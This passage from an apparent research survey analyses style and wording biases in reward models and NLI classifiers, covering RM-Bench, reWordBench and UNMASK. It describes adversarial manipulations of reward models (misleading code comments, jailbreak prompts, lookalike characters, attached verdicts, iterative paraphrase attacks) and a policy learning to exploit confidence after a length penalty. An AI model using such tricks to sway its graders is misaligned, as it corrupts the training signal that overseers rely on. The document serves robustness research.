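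The Normal score provides a check on the formula because style favours neither response in these comparisons. If the model applies the style cue first and uses the intended task to decide the rest, Normal accuracy should equal its accuracy on the comparisons that style does not decide. For the Skywork model, that is 46.6% divided by 57.6%, or 80.9%. If the model instead applies the intended task first and uses style only when it cannot judge by content, it has to guess in those cases when the styles match. Normal accuracy should then be halfway between Easy and Hard.

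| | Skywork | Nemotron-340B | SOLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89.0% | 81.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard | 46.6% | 56.1% | 69.4% |
| Gap | 42.4 | 24.9 | −11.9 |
| Normal, predicted if style acts first | 80.9% | 74.7% | 65.3% |
| The same, calculated by domain and averaged | 77.4% | 73.8% | 68.1% |
| Normal, predicted if the task acts first | 67.8% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| Normal, actual | 74.7% | 71.4% | 67.6% |

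The style-first prediction is closer when calculated separately for each domain, because both ability and the lean towards style differ between domains. It is then too high by 2.7, 2.4 and 0.5 points, while the task-first prediction is too low by 3 to 7 points. The real scores lie between the two, as expected if the models weigh content and style together, but the style-first equations are a fair approximation.

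The calculation by domain matters for SOLAR because its overall gap of −11.9 combines opposite leanings. It favoured concise answers most strongly on harmful prompts, where it scored 95.7% on Hard and 46.7% on Easy. On code it leaned the other way, scoring 42.5% on Hard and 56.0% on Easy.

### Length, detail or Markdown

The style ranking used so far, from concise to detailed to detailed with Markdown, combines at least three features, namely length, amount of detail and formatting. A Hard score cannot show which of these a reward model favors, but individual cells of the grid can help.

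Comparing concise with detailed plain responses excludes the effect of Markdown, while comparing detailed plain with Markdown responses should mostly isolate the effect of formatting. Each cell has a counterpart across the diagonal in which the correct and wrong responses swap styles, and the difference between the two accuracies measures the effect of the swap. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when the correct response is detailed and the wrong one concise, but 35% of the time when the styles are swapped, a gap of 55 points. If the gap for detailed plain and Markdown responses is only 10 points, formatting can explain little of the Hard score.

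The average length of the correct responses, in tokens (words or parts of words), shows how clean these comparisons are.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

Markdown responses are also longer than plain ones. In the safety subset they are twice as long, which the Markdown symbols alone do not explain. In one example about a video game, the Markdown version of a refusal has a headed list of "Positive Gaming Strategies", which the plain version reduces to a sentence about teamwork and fair play. The two versions are nearly equal in length only in the code subset, so the comparison there comes closest to isolating the effect of formatting.

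Liu and colleagues used one of these cells to study length bias. They measured how often reward models chose a concise correct chat answer over a detailed wrong one in plain text, and compared this accuracy with the length bias of language models trained with those reward models. Higher accuracy went with less length bias. The comparison included only four reward models, so the relationship is suggestive at best.

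Separating length from detail is harder, and it matters more because a preference for detail can be reasonable. A grader checking a mathematical solution should value the working, and a summary drops some of it. In Hard comparisons, the correct solution often leaves out its working while the wrong one shows it.

In one RM-Bench coding item, the task is to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The wrong program uses Python's built-in "round" function, which rounds 14.5 down to 14. The concise wrong response gives only the program, while the detailed one also claims, falsely, that the function rounds halves away from zero as required. A grader who doesn't know the function could reasonably find this persuasive, so a reward model that prefers the detailed response might be responding to the argument rather than to length.

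RM-Bench does not vary every dimension of style. Liu and colleagues found that one reward model strongly preferred responses that gave a code snippet with no explanation, and they mention phrases such as "think step by step" as another possible cue.

### Reweighting the training pairs

Changing the training data is a stronger test of the style explanation than comparing cells, because it can show whether the model learned its preference for style from that data. Reward models could learn such a preference from human preference data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer response is preferred 56% to 63% of the time in open datasets.

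The researchers trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B language model on 74,508 preference pairs. It scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, close to the Skywork model's scores. They then gave each training pair a new weight and trained again, in four steps.

1. They sampled many slightly different versions of the trained network, all of which still fitted the training data well.
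2. For each training pair $j$, they measured how its loss varied together with the loss on each RM-Bench group across these versions. Loss is a measure of error that training tries to reduce. They call the result the pair's susceptibility, $\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,\, \ell_j - L)$, where $\phi$ is the loss on Easy, Normal or Hard, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair, and $L$ is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair better also do better on Hard, giving the pair more weight should improve Hard.
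3. They solved for the weights that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, with a smaller reduction on Normal.
4. They retrained the reward model with these weights. About 5% of the pairs had negative weights, and for those they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

The table shows accuracy before and after, averaged over five training runs.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
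|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.3% → 52.2% | 92.2% → 75.4% | 74.9% → 89.1% |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 99.1% → 92.8% | 98.6% → 99.4% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| All | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |

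Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, Easy fell by 14.0, and Normal hardly changed. A weaker preference for elaborate style should produce this pattern, whereas getting better at spotting errors should have raised all three scores. The difficulty of the Hard comparisons alone would not explain why Easy fell by about as much as Hard rose. The result is clearest in Chat, where the gap between Easy and Hard went from 60.6 points to −0.4 while Normal accuracy rose slightly.

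The experiment provides limited independent evidence because Wang and colleagues chose the weights to raise Easy loss and lower Hard loss, then measured success on the same comparisons. Any change that favours plainer responses would produce this trade, including a new preference for short answers that offsets the old preference without removing it. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by only 1.4 points, which suggests that the model did not get much worse overall. But they had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so it isn't a fully independent check either.

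The reweighting tended to lower the weights of pairs in which the preferred response was much longer, with a correlation of −0.23 between the difference in word count and the weight. Bullets and headings showed weaker correlations, which nearly vanished among pairs of similar length. The reweighting therefore acted on length more than on formatting, though length explains only a small part of the variation in the weights.

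To test the effect of length alone, they reweighted the data only by word count, at a comparable strength. In a single run, Hard accuracy rose to 72.0% and Easy accuracy fell to 46.3%, so the model now favoured short responses. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points. They note that a milder reweighting might do better.

The reweighting did not change the gap on code, which stayed at 44 points, so some feature of the more elaborate responses kept raising their scores. That feature may be the explanations rather than the length, since concise code responses are already about 80% as long as detailed ones. The training data may also have contained too few useful coding pairs for new weights to help. In either case, "style bias" may refer to different cues in chat and in code.

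### An overcorrection and its cause

On harmless prompts, the reweighted model did worse even when the styles matched, often preferring an unnecessary refusal to a helpful answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred response was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had their labels reversed.

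A helpful answer is naturally longer than "I can't help with that", so these pairs look like examples of length bias even though they teach something useful. When the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1, the drop in Easy accuracy on harmless prompts shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points. The overall gain on Hard was 14.6 points, no smaller than before.

Setting a separate target for each domain also avoided most of the damage. Hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 5.6, and overall accuracy rose by 1.7. But accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points.

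Retraining Gemma 2 2B and 27B with the weights calculated on the 9B model also raised Hard accuracy, by 16.0 and 13.6 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points. The bias towards style therefore seems to come partly from the data and partly from how a given model family learns from it.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Other methods adjust the trained model or its scores without changing the training. They can target a specific feature directly, so in principle they can provide better evidence of which feature is responsible.

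Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared three debiasing methods on two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion). The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty for each character. The second, length regression, estimates how reward usually changes with length and subtracts that effect. Their own method identifies neurons whose activity correlates with length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes them at their median values.

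Wang and colleagues describe SteerRM as the closest published method to theirs. It also suppresses features, using a sparse autoencoder to find the ones that respond to Markdown. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. The next table gives the change in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points, for each of these methods.

| Method | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
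|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per character | GRM | −2.7 | +0.1 | +5.6 |
| Length regression | GRM | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 |
| Length regression | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Fixed neurons | GRM | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| Fixed neurons | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| SteerRM | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |

Length regression reduced GRM's gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 41.0 points to 2.6. It overcorrected FsfairX, whose Hard accuracy rose to 80.1% against 59.6% on Easy, so a preference for elaborate responses had become a preference for plain ones. Because 80.1% was the highest Hard accuracy in the table, anyone who looked only at Hard would have considered this the best result.

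These results don't establish that length caused the original gap. The elaborate responses are also the longest, so subtracting points for length lowers their scores and would raise Hard accuracy even if the reward model had been responding to Markdown or to the amount of working shown.

SteerRM provides better evidence about Markdown, because it identified the Markdown features using separate pairs of texts made for the purpose. Suppressing those features narrowed the gap by 14.2 points. Liu and colleagues had measured a gap of 42.4 points for the same reward model, so Markdown may account for about a third of it. The rest could come from length or detail, or from formatting that the suppressed features did not capture. When SteerRM used RM-Bench samples to find the features instead, accuracy on Hard rose by 13.2 points, which shows how much access to the benchmark can help.

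Fixing the neurons had almost no effect on Hard accuracy. Either the method missed the neurons that matter, or the preference is spread over too many of them. Shinoda and colleagues suspect their tuning chose too few neurons for FsfairX, about 1,900 compared with 21,000 for GRM.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. It prepares one edit for each of several attributes, such as length, formatting, confidence and flattery, then chooses edits for a new dataset by how strongly each attribute affects the scores there. Combining several edits raised average Hard accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%. Because the method never uses RM-Bench's correct answers, this gain is more independent than the one from reweighting. But the main results give only Hard accuracy, and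 a gain on Hard alone can easily be an overcorrection, as FsfairX shows.

### Newer models that penalise length

Some developers now curate their training data to remove the preference for length, but this can overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They measured how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, with and without padding, to the incorrect one.

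An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, performed at chance on the unpadded solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was padded. However, padding the correct solution made several newer models more likely to prefer the incorrect one. The correct response is the longer one in this test, as in RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, so a Hard score would not reveal this problem.

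This experiment also separates length from detail better than RM-Bench, because padding a finished solution adds many words but little information. A reward model can score detailed answers higher on RM-Bench and still score padded ones lower, so "length bias" covers more than one tendency.

The researchers tried to remove the effect with a linear probe, a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to some feature. They subtracted the average activity for concise solutions from the average for padded ones, which gives a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ just before the model computes its score:

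$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

This narrowed the gap between padded and unpadded solutions for both the older model, which favoured length, and the newer ones, which penalised it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. A fixed length penalty would have made the newer models worse.

Removing the probe also worked when the reward models had to choose the best of many responses. On held-out GSM8K problems with 64 solutions each, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The chosen solutions were correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. The small gain suggests that length was not a major cause of wrong choices on these problems. The method did not work for the tendency to reward agreement with the user, because suppressing agreement with users who were wrong also suppressed agreement with users who were right.

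### When one bias replaces another

A language model trained with a corrected reward can also learn to exploit another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, either without a length penalty or with a penalty at one of two strengths. The penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

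One proposed explanation is that length and confidence both raise the reward. When longer answers no longer raise it, training puts more pressure on the features that still do, such as confidence. This shift is called reward bias substitution.

They also prove that a correction can get the same score on a fixed set of responses whether it succeeds, shifts the problem to another feature, or goes too far and reduces the true quality of the trained model's answers. This is because training moves the language model towards responses that the set does not contain. The remedy is to examine what the trained model writes and track several features at once. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to distinguish success from the other two outcomes.

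RM-Bench is a fixed set, so a smaller gap between Easy and Hard shows that a reward model relies less on style in these nine comparisons, but it doesn't show what a language model would learn from that reward model. *BIASREDUCER* ran one such training test, with more encouraging results. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 331 words after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. A separate language model rated the answers from the second version slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29) and found them less flattering.

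### Where the best reward models stand

The best reward models now score far above chance on Hard. The table shows some of the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2's developers published and Wang and colleagues reproduce.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 46.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 38.1 |
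| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |
| The same, with 40 million training pairs | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 4.1 |

The last two models have 8 billion parameters, like the model that led in 2024, so the improvement did not come from size. The main change was in the data. The developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, while the earlier Skywork dataset had about 77,000.

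Unlike the reweighted Gemma model, these models improved on both Normal and Hard, so they are better at telling correct responses from wrong ones. That alone could narrow the gap. If a reward model adds separate scores for content and style, penalizing errors more heavily leaves fewer pairs close enough for style to change the ranking, even if extra length still raises the score as much as before. It is also worth checking whether their large training sets overlap with RM-Bench, whose prompts come largely from public datasets.

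A high Hard score does not rule out a length bias elsewhere. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 86.5% on Hard, but it showed some effect of length on GSM8K, as did every other model that Fein and colleagues tested.

In *BIASREDUCER*, a smaller model from the same series, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored 60.0% on RM-Bench Hard but only 22.9% on Arena-StyleConflict, another test of style, which counts whichever chatbot response people preferred as correct. The preferred responses were not checked for errors, so the 22.9% may partly reflect a difference between popular and accurate answers.

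## reWordBench: reward models on reworded inputs

RM-Bench varies only the style of the responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on a wider range of changes. It altered items from an existing test, RewardBench, in 28 ways that should leave the ranking of the two responses the same, from typos to misleading comments in code. Several of the changes pushed some of the ten leading reward models tested below 50% accuracy.

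*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Nearly half (1,431) are Reasoning items, with 984 programming tasks and 447 mathematics problems. The others are Safety (740), Chat (358) and Chat Hard (456). In Chat Hard, the worse response often looks good but answers a slightly different prompt. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, as in RM-Bench.

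### Symmetric and asymmetric changes

Most of the 28 changes are symmetric. They treat both responses alike, for example by adding quotation marks or typos, or by paraphrasing. Such a change can make the responses harder to compare, which should pull accuracy towards 50%, as randomising the colours would in Colored MNIST. An asymmetric change treats the responses differently, so it can make a cue favour the wrong response and push accuracy below 50%, as reversing the colours would.

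The symmetric changes mostly behaved this way. Putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text lowered no model's score by more than 2 points. Replacing letters with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e", lowered scores far more. Skywork-Critic-70B fell from 92% to 59% and GRM-8B from 90% to 51%. A person would see no difference, but a language model receives different character codes and probably cannot read much of the text. Some symmetric changes also garble the meaning. Converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", so the reward model is not the only cause of a lower score after that change.

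The next table lists changes that took at least one model below 50%.

| Change | Items | Models below 50% | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of faulty code | 164 | 8 | 10% |
| The other response's code added at the end | 164 | 7 | 13% |
| Jailbreak prompt 2 | 490 | 2 | 8% |
| Jailbreak prompt 3 | 490 | 3 | 12% |
| Prompt in the Rot-13 cipher | 2,985 | 1 | 28% |
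| Prompt in the Rot-2 cipher | 2,985 | 1 | 19% |
| Correct response quoted in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 2,985 | 1 | 44% |

### Good code marked as bad

As a control for the misleading comments, Wu and colleagues also tested a version with "# bad" after every line of *both* programs, which adds the same clutter but favours neither response. The table shows accuracy on the 164 Python items.

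| Reward model | Original | "# bad" on both | Misleading comments | Other code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-3B | 96% | 90% | 10% | 47% |
| GRM-8B | 96% | 88% | 32% | 50% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 93% | 93% | 22% | 15% |
| URM-8B | 86% | 89% | 15% | 13% |
| QRM-8B | 70% | 91% | 18% | 21% |
| InternLM2-20B | 96% | 94% | 56% | 39% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 80% | 60% | 39% | 49% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 97% | 93% | 21% | 62% |
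| Skywork-Critic-70B | 99% | 99% | 42% | 49% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 98% | 94% | 63% | 81% |

Comments on both programs barely lowered most models' accuracy, so the sharp drop in the next column must come from the difference between "good" and "bad". If the control score is the model's accuracy without a misleading cue, the cue-following equations from the first section imply that Skywork-Llama-8B followed the comments on 76% of the items. Self-taught-evaluator-70B's accuracy stayed above 50%, but by the same calculation it followed the comments on 33% of the items.

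This identifies the cue more precisely than most challenge sets do, but it does not show that the models learned it as a shortcut from code with such comments. A comment is also a claim about the code, and a human grader who could not work out what a program does might believe it. The scores also do not show whether the models penalised "bad" or rewarded "good". Testing that would require a version with comments on only one response.

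The results of adding the other response's code are harder to interpret. Every Python solution in RewardBench ends with a return statement, so code placed after it never runs. After the change, both responses contain the same two pieces of code in opposite orders. A model that does not work out which piece runs has little basis for choosing between them and should score about 50%, as four of the models did. The scores of 47% and 49% are within sampling error of chance, so only four of the seven scores under 50% are clearly below it. The models with those four scores tended to prefer the response with the correct code second, perhaps because they failed to follow the program and the end of a response had more influence on their scores.

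### The boxed answers

In RewardBench's mathematics items, the format of a solution reveals whether it is correct. The correct solutions are human-written and all put the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong ones come from a language model and all give it under the heading "# Answer". A reward model could get all 447 items right by choosing the solution with the box.

When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from just over 95% to 73%, and Skywork-Gemma-27B's fell from 91% to 71%. The two Skywork critics lost about 15 points each, while InternLM2-20B scored 94% before the swap and 95% after it.

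The drop is good evidence that the models rely on format, even though none fell below 50%. The swap turns cue-aligned items into cue-opposed ones without changing the problems or the reasoning, so natural difficulty can't explain the difference. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked about 100 fewer of the 447 items correctly after the swap, so the format must have determined its ranking on at least that many.

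Under the cue-following model, the gap of about 23 points means that the reward model followed the format on about 23% of the items. Its accuracy on the rest is 73% divided by 77%, or about 95%. A model this accurate would score below chance only if it followed the format on more than 47% of the items. If the reward model instead judges by content first and uses the format only when it is unsure, the same scores imply that it judged about 68% of the items by content and followed the format on most of the others. Under both assumptions, the reward model relies substantially, but not entirely, on the format.

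The swap also lowered the rewards of the correct responses and raised those of the wrong ones. Because each response lost one format and gained the other, the reward models could be favoring the box, penalizing the heading, or both. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models have overfitted to these particular formats. A preference for boxed answers could also come from mathematical training text in general, where final answers are often boxed.

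### Low scores when the responses stay the same

The remaining changes in the table of low scores alter only the prompt. Quoting the correct response in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, still treats the two responses differently because the instruction applies to only one of them. With this change, URM-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%, well outside sampling error on 2,985 items. The model may penalize a response for repeating text that the prompt says to ignore. If so, quoting the wrong response instead should raise its accuracy.

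A jailbreak is a prompt designed to stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. On the 490 items with added jailbreaks, the better response is always the refusal, so a general preference for compliance is enough to produce a very low score, just as a general preference for the entailment label is on the non-entailment half of HANS. Self-taught-evaluator-70B fell from 91% to 8% when the prompt described an amoral character who never refuses. This model reads the prompt and both responses together before picking one, so it may have followed the instructions in the prompt. But the two Skywork critics also work this way, and they scored at least 89% with the same jailbreak. Some reward models favor compliance even without a jailbreak. Lambert and colleagues found that UltraRM-13b preferred the refusal for only 18% of dangerous requests, but was right on 94.8% of harmless requests that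 sound dangerous.

The most puzzling result was GRM-8B's drop from 92% accuracy to 28% when prompts were encoded with Rot-13, and to 19% with Rot-2. Rot-13 replaces each letter of the prompt with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and Rot-2 moves each letter two places. The responses stay in plain English. Nine other models scored between 59% and 86% on these items, as one would expect from a change that hides information.

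If GRM-8B could not decode the prompt, it may have judged the responses by their style alone, and on some items style favours the wrong one. This is most likely on Chat Hard, which includes a subset where the worse response answers a different but similar instruction. Lambert and colleagues report that, with readable prompts, the reward model Starling-RM-7B-alpha scored 23.9% on that subset and 45.8% on Chat Hard as a whole. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model with 2 billion parameters scored 33.3% on the unaltered Chat Hard items.

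But Chat Hard is too small to account for GRM-8B's result. If the model had got every Chat Hard item wrong and guessed on the rest, it would have scored 42%. A score of 19% means about 570 correct rankings, and even if all of them had been Reasoning items, they would make up only 40% of that category. So GRM-8B must have scored below 50% on Reasoning too. Many of the programs in Reasoning differ from their faulty versions by only one or two tokens, so a preference for a particular style should have little effect on the rankings. The question should also matter less in Reasoning, since Xu and colleagues found that deleting the question from mathematics items generally changed reward scores less than deleting solution steps.

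Tied scores could partly explain GRM-8B's 19% accuracy. Wu and colleagues count a ranking as correct only if the better response gets a strictly higher score, so a tie is an error. If an unreadable prompt makes GRM-8B give both responses nearly the same score, rounding could turn many close comparisons into ties, especially between almost identical programs. The chance level would then be below 50%, and 19% accuracy would not necessarily mean that the model preferred the wrong responses. Counting the ties would test this.

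### Training for equal scores on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording by training one to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, and had a language model paraphrase each response. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ with rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, training minimises the average of

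$$(R(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x,y)-R(x,\tilde{y}))^2,$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score. The first term rewards accurate ratings, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. The researchers set $\alpha$, the strength of this penalty, to 10. The table compares the result with a reward model trained on the ratings alone. Each cell gives accuracy on the original items, then accuracy on the altered ones.

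| Category | Standard training | Drop | Paraphrase training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy from original to altered items shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original items, since accuracy on the altered ones rose by only 3.6 points. On Safety, accuracy fell on both sets. The paraphrase-trained model was still more useful than the other model for selecting responses and choosing training data. A language model judge preferred its results in up to 59% of comparisons.

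Training on paraphrases also helped with other changes. On Chat Hard, the drop from paraphrases barely shrank (from 6.6 to 6.4 points), while the drop from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. If each change had exploited a separate learned cue, training on paraphrases should not have helped with the others. A general oversensitivity to wording explains this better, because the penalty would reduce it for every kind of change.

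More specific cues may be harder to remove this way. The drop shrank by the smallest proportion on Reasoning, the category with the misleading comments, added code and swapped answer formats. But HelpSteer2 consists mainly of open-ended conversations, so a lack of code and mathematics in the training data could also explain the weaker effect.

### Later tests

Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench with 23 changes to the inputs, because Wu and colleagues had not released the original. A standard reward model based on Gemma 2 9B scored 81.2% on RewardBench and 60.0% on the rebuilt items, so the general loss of accuracy does not depend on the original wording of the changes.

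They then added two kinds of training pairs. In the first, a language model rewrote a response to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. In the second, two responses appeared with an unrelated question, and the reward model had to score them equally. Accuracy rose to 87.8% on RewardBench and 72.7% on the altered items, so the smaller drop does not come from worse performance on the original items, as it partly did with paraphrase training. But these averages combine symmetric and asymmetric changes, so they do not show how much the model still relied on any one cue.

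Newer reward models are also sensitive to verdicts attached to a response. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a test of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest models on RM-Bench. The researchers added a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. This reversed 36% of the model's correct rankings on a set of harmlessness comparisons and 85% on pairs based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

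These figures overstate the effect of a typical warning. The researchers tried up to five pairs of phrases on each item and counted a reversal if any pair worked, so the average pair may have reversed as few as 7% of the rankings on the first set and 17% on the second. They also left out items the model had already ranked wrongly, so the results cannot be compared with a chance level of 50%. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they report no control that adds the same phrase to both responses.

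On the TruthfulQA pairs, the model scored 28.4% before the researchers added a phrase. They had labelled a generated answer as the worse one if it differed too much from the reference answer on an automatic measure. Some of these answers may have been correct but differently worded, so faulty labels could explain part of the low score.

Even a paraphrase can become a directed attack if someone searches for one that reverses the ranking. In the same study, GPT-4o rewrote the words that most influenced the scores, for up to 15 rounds, and reversed 41% of the correct harmlessness rankings. Wu and colleagues' paraphrases did not depend on the reward model's scores, so they could not target its weaknesses.

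The researchers also used some of the reversed rankings to train a small correction to the reward scores. On new harmlessness pairs with the same phrases, it restored 81.3% of the correct rankings. With phrases in different words, such as "Quality tag: LOW", it still restored 68.7%. The cue therefore seems broader than particular words like "warning" or "harmful", and closer to any stated verdict on the response.

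## UNMASK: editing a suspected cue out of the text

Unless researchers planted a cue themselves, they have to find the cues in the training data and then show which one a model uses. In *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava automate both steps for text classifiers. They have a language model rewrite real examples to remove a suspected cue without changing the correct answer, and then they measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. Srikanth and Rudinger's premise edits instead changed the correct answer and left the suspected cues in place.

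### From a pattern to a tested cue

The main experiment looks for cues in MNLI and tests them on BERT and RoBERTa.

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code that is true or false for any pair. This gave 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and faulty code.
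2. Statistical tests keep the rules that go with one label in part of the sample and again in a held-out part. The researchers ranked these rules by strength, precision and coverage, and took the top ten.
3. A screen checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's label too often on pairs where the cue is present but that label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits the cue out of pairs that have the cue's label, and the researchers measure the change in the classifier's probability for that label.
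5. The confirmed rules then divide the training data into groups, which the researchers use to train a less biased classifier.

One of the ten rules is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" or "didn't". The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with such a word as without one. (The paper's introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but the detailed results give it for the whole list.) About 53% of the pairs with a negation word were contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of the others.

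The researchers first screened the rule by counting how often the classifier labeled pairs as contradictions when they contained a negation word but were not contradictions. This rate was significantly higher than on pairs without a negation word. They then tested versions of 421 contradictions edited to remove the negation words. A program confirmed that none of the 21 words remained, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labeled each edited pair without access to the intended label. BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by 7.9 points on average, which confirmed the rule because the drop was larger than 3 points and significant at the 1% level.

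### Why the screen is not enough

Like a below-chance test, the screen uses cue-opposed items and checks whether the errors go to the label the cue favours. It is more sensitive because it compares the errors with those on cue-free items instead of with guessing. For example, if a classifier wrongly answers "contradiction" on 20% of the pairs with a negation word and 6% of those without one, the screen can detect the difference even though accuracy is far above chance.

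But Ravuru and Srivastava do not accept a positive result as proof, because another feature of the same pairs could cause the errors. For example, one of their rules requires "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. The last three words are all on the negation rule's list of 21, so every pair that satisfies this rule also satisfies the negation rule. A classifier that reacted only to negation words would probably produce a positive result for both rules. All ten rules produced positive results on both models, so the screen did not eliminate any of them.

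### Ten rules on two models

The edits confirmed nine of the ten rules on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and they confirmed the same rules in all three training runs of each model. The table shows the drops for BERT in percentage points.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
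| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
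| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

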